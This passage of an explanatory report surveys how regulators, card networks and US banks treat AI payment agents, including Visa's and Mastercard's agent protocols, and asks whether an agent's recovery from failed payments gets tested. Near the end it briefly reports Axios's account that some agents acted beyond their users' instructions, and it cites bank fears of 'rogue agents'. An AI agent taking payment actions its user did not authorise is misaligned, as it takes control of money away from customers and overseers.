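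The exclusion doesn't exempt agents from other rules. US banks must operate safely and soundly, with adequate internal controls, and the rules on payment errors apply whichever software sent the payment. US examiners' guidance on business continuity covers backups and recovery exercises for a bank's systems generally. If a broker uses an agent to send orders to an exchange, the market access rule also applies. These sources support testing recovery, but they don't set the result an agent must achieve to pass.

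Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends testing agents before deployment, introducing them gradually and monitoring them after release. An operator could use it to justify starting the invoice agent with a few suppliers, but would still have to decide what recovery evidence to require before adding more.

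SAFR, a Singaporean paper of July 2026, covers records, runtime checks on an agent's actions, and remediation after a failure. The paper isn't supervisory guidance, so it doesn't create a duty to test recovery before release. A runtime check may block a bad payment, and a good record may help the company correct one, but neither shows before release that the correction will work.

### What card networks verify

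Card networks can impose conditions through their contracts with banks, merchants and payment companies. These conditions are private policy, not law, but a business that doesn't meet them may be unable to accept or make card payments. Visa's and Mastercard's published designs for agent payments focus on identifying the agent and limiting what it can do with a card.

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An approved agent signs its requests to a merchant, and the merchant checks the signature to distinguish the agent from an unknown bot. The signature contains a timestamp and a number that should be used only once, so the merchant can reject a copy of an intercepted request.

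This protection doesn't prevent an agent from buying something twice. If an agent loses the merchant's reply and starts a new purchase, it signs the new request with a new timestamp and number, so the second signature is as valid as the first. The merchant still needs an idempotency key or an order number to catch the repeat.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers and verifies agents and gives them tokens. These stand in for the customer's card number and can limit how the agents use them. A token that permits only one purchase of up to 50 dollars can keep a mistake small, but a token with a monthly limit of 1,000 dollars could let the agent make the same 50-dollar purchase 20 times.

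Both designs make it easier to establish which agent acted and what it had permission to do, but neither makes a valid signature or token conditional on passing a recovery test. An operator that has registered its agent with a card network still has to run its own recovery tests.

### US banks restrict outside agents

Large US banks have recently become stricter about third-party AI agents that customers use. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes a series of restrictions in mid-October and suggests that the launch of Muse, Meta's personal assistant, prompted them. The banks were mainly concerned about agents that log in with a customer's username and password. The table also draws on IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

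| Institution | Restriction | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents can't log in as the customer | Reading balances and other data through open-banking providers |
| Citigroup | Outside agents can't log in or make transactions | Limited reading through certain approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Building connections that can read information but not move money |
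| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to consumer deposits | Working with AI providers so that a person authorises outgoing money |
| Wells Fargo | New terms from 24 November, but no outright block | Agents at the customer's own risk |

Morgan Stanley has also blocked third-party agents from its platforms. Wells Fargo's new terms permit agents but reserve the right to limit or end their access, although some press reports count it among the banks blocking them. The Wells Fargo terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's updated agreement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar provision.

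The banks gave several reasons. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spoke of protecting customers from "rogue agents", according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, wanted to keep control of authentication and the customer's experience. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that he also worried that neither banks nor customers could control an outside agent's actions. Bank of America is working on rules for who is liable when an agent makes a payment.

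Commercial interests may also have played a part. The National Law Review points out that agents could automatically move money from checking accounts paying about 0.1% interest to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%, and cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, so it doesn't seem to object to every automated transfer.

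None of the reported reasons concerns whether an agent can recover from a failed or uncertain payment. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* comes closest, mentioning that banks are planning for the "day after" a catastrophic AI event. Such plans cover the bank's own response to a crisis and don't include a recovery test that an outside agent could pass to regain access to payments.

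An agent that uses a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank and leaves no separate audit trail. If the agent's software crashed during several transfers, the bank's records might not show which payments the agent had made and which the customer had made by hand. Giving each agent its own credentials would improve security and make reconciliation after a crash easier.

The restrictions are mostly precautionary. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money because agents accessed their accounts. Morgan Stanley had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, and Schwab was blocking only about 10 to 20 attempts a week. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that some agents had acted beyond their users' instructions.

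These policies don't necessarily affect the invoice agent, which sends payments through an interface its company has arranged with the bank. But the National Law Review advises banks to consider adding terms on AI agents to their treasury management agreements, which cover business payment services. A company should check whether its agreement permits an agent to send payments, and whether the agent needs separate credentials.

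Read-only access is enough for reconciliation if the data arrive quickly and include pending payments. The cost of frequent checks is uncertain because US regulators are still deciding whether banks may charge for access to customers' data. A 2024 rule would have required banks to share the data for free, but a court has blocked its enforcement. A proposed replacement went to the White House for review in August 2026.
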